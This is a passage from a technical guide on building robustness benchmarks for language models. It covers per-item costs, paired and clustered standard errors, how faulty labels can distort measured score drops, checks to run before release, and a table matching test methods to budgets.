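|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written question | $50 | $150 | 75% | $267 |
| Crowdworker's question | $2.10 | $7.00 | 85% | $10.71 |
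| Template | $100 | $14 | 90% | $127, or $2.53 for each of 50 instances |
| Model-generated question | $0.10 | $4.20 | 73% | $5.89 |
| Reworded question | $0.01 | $4.20 | 93% or 50% | $4.53 or $8.42 |
| Rewritten document | $0.10 | $8.00 | 60% | $13.50 |
| Real session | $0 | $4.00 | 12% | $33 |

Prices vary a lot (reviewing *FLUKE* cost only about €1 per item), so a builder should substitute local prices. But reviewing makes up nearly the whole cost in all three rows where a model writes the text, so cheaper generation would save almost nothing. Better filters would save money by raising the acceptance rate.

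If a model first screens the real sessions at five cents each and people read only the usable ones, the cost falls from $33 to about $4.40, assuming the model makes no mistakes.

Contrast sets cost more than the same number of separate items. If 85% of crowdworkers' items pass and the builder discards any group of four with a faulty item, only 52% of groups survive (0.85⁴). A complete group then costs about $70, compared with $43 for four separate items. Repairing faulty items is therefore usually worthwhile.

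These figures exclude the cost of running the benchmark. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of AI agents, or $1.84 per run. At that price, testing nine models on 500 agent tasks and ten variants of each would cost about $91,000.

### How many pairs

The precision of a measured drop depends on how many answers flip between the two versions of the items. Let *p* be the share of pairs that go from right to wrong, *q* the share that go from wrong to right, and *N* the number of pairs. Then

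drop = *p* − *q*

standard error = √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *N*).

Suppose that in 500 pairs, 8% go from right to wrong and 4% go the other way. The drop is 4 points, and the standard error is √((0.12 − 0.0016) / 500), or about 1.5 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from 1 to 7 points. The data therefore show a drop, but its size is very uncertain.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model on two versions of a test. Ignoring the pairing discards information. If the model scored 80% on the originals and 76% on the changed versions, treating these as results from separate tests would give a standard error of 2.6 points and an interval for the drop of −1 to 9 points, which includes zero.

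A builder can also use the formula to choose the number of pairs. If 12% of answers flip in total, a benchmark needs about 580 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point drop. It needs about 2,350 pairs for a 2-point drop and about 9,400 for a 1-point drop. A pilot with 100 pairs gives a rough estimate of the flip rate.

Comparing the robustness of two models takes even more data, because both drops are uncertain. If each has a standard error of 1.5 points and the models' flips are unrelated, the difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The benchmark would then rank two models with true drops of 2 and 4 points in the wrong order about 18% of the time. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would require roughly 4,700 pairs.

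Testing many models or changes also produces more false alarms. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about a software library for comparing test results, reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models. Even though the test has 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Those gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant without the correction. The analysis had only overall scores, and a paired test, which compares models' answers question by question, might have found fewer uncertain gaps. A robustness benchmark that tests 15 changes on three models involves 45 comparisons. Even if none of the changes had any effect, about two of those comparisons would appear significant at the usual 5% threshold.

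Randomness in a model's responses adds further noise. Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, two responses per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of responses reduces it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against switching off random sampling just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions. A builder who wants to know how a product will behave should therefore test it with the settings its users will have.

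### Ten variants of one seed

Writing 50 seed items with ten variants each gives 500 pairs, but these carry much less information than 500 pairs from separate seeds. All ten variants of a seed share its topic, its difficulty and the model's one result on it. One lucky correct answer on the seed may therefore produce ten right-to-wrong flips, while a wrong answer rules out such flips in all ten pairs.

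For items that come in groups, Miller uses a clustered standard error, which takes account of how similar the results within each group are. When every group has *m* items and the average correlation within groups is *r*, it is approximately

clustered standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0, ten variants count as ten items. With a correlation of 1, they count as one.

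Miller reports clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on several benchmarks. MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic questions, each in ten languages, is the closest of these to a robustness benchmark. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, the ratio was 3.05.

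The correlation for accuracy drops may differ from the one for accuracy, but suppose the MGSM ratio applied to the 4-point drop:

| Design | Pairs | Standard error of the drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 seeds, one variant each | 500 | 1.5 points | 1 to 7 |
| 50 seeds, ten variants each | 500 | 2.9 points | −2 to 10 |
| 500 seeds, ten variants each | 5,000 | 0.9 points | 2 to 6 |

To estimate the average drop, a builder should therefore spend money on more seeds before adding variants or more instances of one template, even at $2.53 per instance. Extra variants are still useful for comparing kinds of change or measuring worst-case accuracy.

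### Drops caused by broken labels

A confidence interval covers only chance. Suppose the rewriting made 3% of the labels wrong, which is 15 of the 500 changed items. If the model had the original right and also answers the changed version correctly, the score still records a right-to-wrong flip. In the worst case, this happens on all 15 items:

| | Measured | After correcting the 15 labels |
|---|---|---|
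| Right to wrong | 40 | 25 |
| Wrong to right | 20 | 20 |
| Drop | 4 points | 1 point |

Up to 3 of the 4 points may therefore come from errors in the benchmark. McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would produce. For 40 flips against 20, it gives a p-value of about 0.01. Removing the 15 possible false flips leaves 25 against 20 and a p-value of about 0.55, which is not good evidence of a drop. If the broken labels fell at random and the model got 80% of the originals right, about 12 of the 15 would produce false flips, which would still account for 2.4 points.

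Wrong labels can also hide a drop, because a model that ignores a change like the one in the careless paraphrase about returns is still marked correct. If 3% of the labels are wrong, the true drop could be up to 3 points larger or smaller than the measured one.

Adding more items would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error from wrong labels. With 5,000 independent pairs, the interval would narrow to between 3 and 5 points, but 3 points could still come from wrong labels.

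If people check 100 randomly chosen items and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they check 300 and find none, that limit falls to about 1%. At $4.20 per item, checking 300 costs $1,260 and checking 500 costs $2,100, so the builder of a 500-item test might as well check every item.

### Checks before release

*Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, gives advice on what else to check. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 conference papers to 2,189, and a language model and then people narrowed those to 445. Then 29 experts recorded how each paper defined, tested and justified what it measured.

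Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% compared models with people. Most (78.2%) defined the property they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. At least 27.0% of the benchmarks relied partly on whatever data was easy to obtain.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

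1. Define the property precisely.
2. Measure that property and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim that the score measures the property.

The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also didn't test whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations give more accurate results. Most of the recommendations follow from basic principles of measurement, though, and they lead to six practical checks. The checks below start with labels because a wrong label affects every later result.

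**Label audit.** People answer the changed items without seeing the labels, and the builder compares the fault rate with the smallest score drop that would matter. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disputed 15.4% of the public questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, even after an earlier audit had led to corrections. The rate depends on the rule for settling disagreements. In a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, it was about 18% when several reviewers considered each dispute, but 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. A builder should choose the rule before the audit and report it with the fault rate.

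**Human scores on both versions.** Each person should see only one version of any item, so that the comparison of difficulty is fair. If models lose 4 points on the changed items and people lose 3, the changed items are probably harder or faulty, and little of the models' drop reflects a weakness specific to models. The sample also has to be large enough to measure the human drop. If 10% of answers change between right and wrong, the drop has a standard error of about 3 points with 100 pairs and 1.4 points with 500. Collecting one answer to each version of 500 pairs would cost about $1,400.

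To get a baseline without the passage, the builder removes the document and runs the models again. If a model still answers 85% of the returns questions correctly, it could pass the changed version without reading it. For questions that have no passage, the builder can hide the question and show only the answer options.

Bean and colleagues recommend similar baselines for any other skill that a test requires. For example, if a model has to answer in a particular format, testers should first check that it can do so on very easy questions. On GSM8K, they would let the model give a formula and have a program calculate the result, so that arithmetic mistakes don't count as poor reasoning.

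The builder can check whether a result depends on the generator by having a second model change the same seed items and comparing the drops in score. If one model's paraphrases cause a 4-point drop and the other's cause none, people should read both sets to find out why. For hand-written items, a second group of writers serves the same purpose. The test models should also come from several developers, in case a developer's models have an advantage on items that one of them generated.

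To check whether a ranking is stable, the builder draws many random samples of seed items, keeping each seed with all its variants, and ranks the models on each sample. If two models swap places in 20% of the samples, the builder should report them as tied. The library that Chandrahas describes can resample seeds and their variants as whole groups.

A stable ranking may still measure the wrong thing. Kearns (2025), in the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looks for the abilities that explain scores across many benchmarks. One existing approach, from psychology, infers hidden abilities from patterns in the scores but doesn't account for model size, so the "abilities" it finds often reflect little more than size. Another approach predicts scores with scaling laws, which relate performance to size, but it doesn't account for measurement error and overfits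 the particular benchmarks.

Kearns combines the psychological and scaling-law approaches in a model where size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined model explained the scores more simply than the psychological approach. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

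The thesis is about general abilities rather than robustness, and its method needs results from many models and benchmarks. But a builder can use a simpler version, which is to compare models of similar size and similar accuracy on the original items. If these models don't differ in robustness, the benchmark may only be separating strong models from weak ones.

To check for contamination, the builder compares results on public items with results on a matched private set. Bean and colleagues also recommend a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that helps developers find the test in their training data and remove it. The string works only if developers search for it. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without, then removed those whose answers were easy to find. A low fidelity score alone does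 not justify rejecting a rewording.

Safety tests built from records need one more check, a comparison of their realism with that of real transcripts.

A benchmark that fails a check may still support a narrower claim. If people also score 3 points lower on the changed items, for example, the builder can drop the faulty items and report results for the rest. If the ranking of models is unstable, the test may show that all the models have the same weakness.

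### Matching the method to the purpose

The table uses the prices above and assumes 500 pairs unless it gives another number. The price of a new item includes both the original and a reworded version, except in the row on specialist knowledge. The budgets exclude staff time, the later checks and the cost of running the models.

| Purpose | Available data | Approximate budget | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
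| Test typos, formatting and paraphrases | Questions with reliable labels | $2,300–4,200 | Reword each question once and check every label |
| Get a first result on a company's own documents | Documents without questions | $5,200 | Generate questions with several models, reword them, and add a small hand-written set for comparison |
| Test rules about dates, amounts or logic | A rule that a program can apply | $6,300 for 50 templates | Use templates that produce contrast sets, and keep some private |
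| Test the response to revised documents | Old and new versions of pages | $6,800 | Make controlled edits, and add a smaller set of real revisions |
| Test negation, exceptions and other fine distinctions | Passages and trained writers | $17,000 for 250 groups of four | Have people write contrast sets |
| Separate models whose drops differ by 2 points | Enough passages for thousands of separate seeds | $72,000 for 4,700 pairs | Have people write the questions, reword each one once, and keep half the pairs private |
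| Test specialist knowledge | Access to experts | $134,000 before any variants | Have experts write the questions and check each edited version |
| Forecast behaviour after release | Recent conversations from users who have consented | $2,200 for 500 screened sessions | Replay conversations to estimate failure rates, and continue some of them to look for rare failures |
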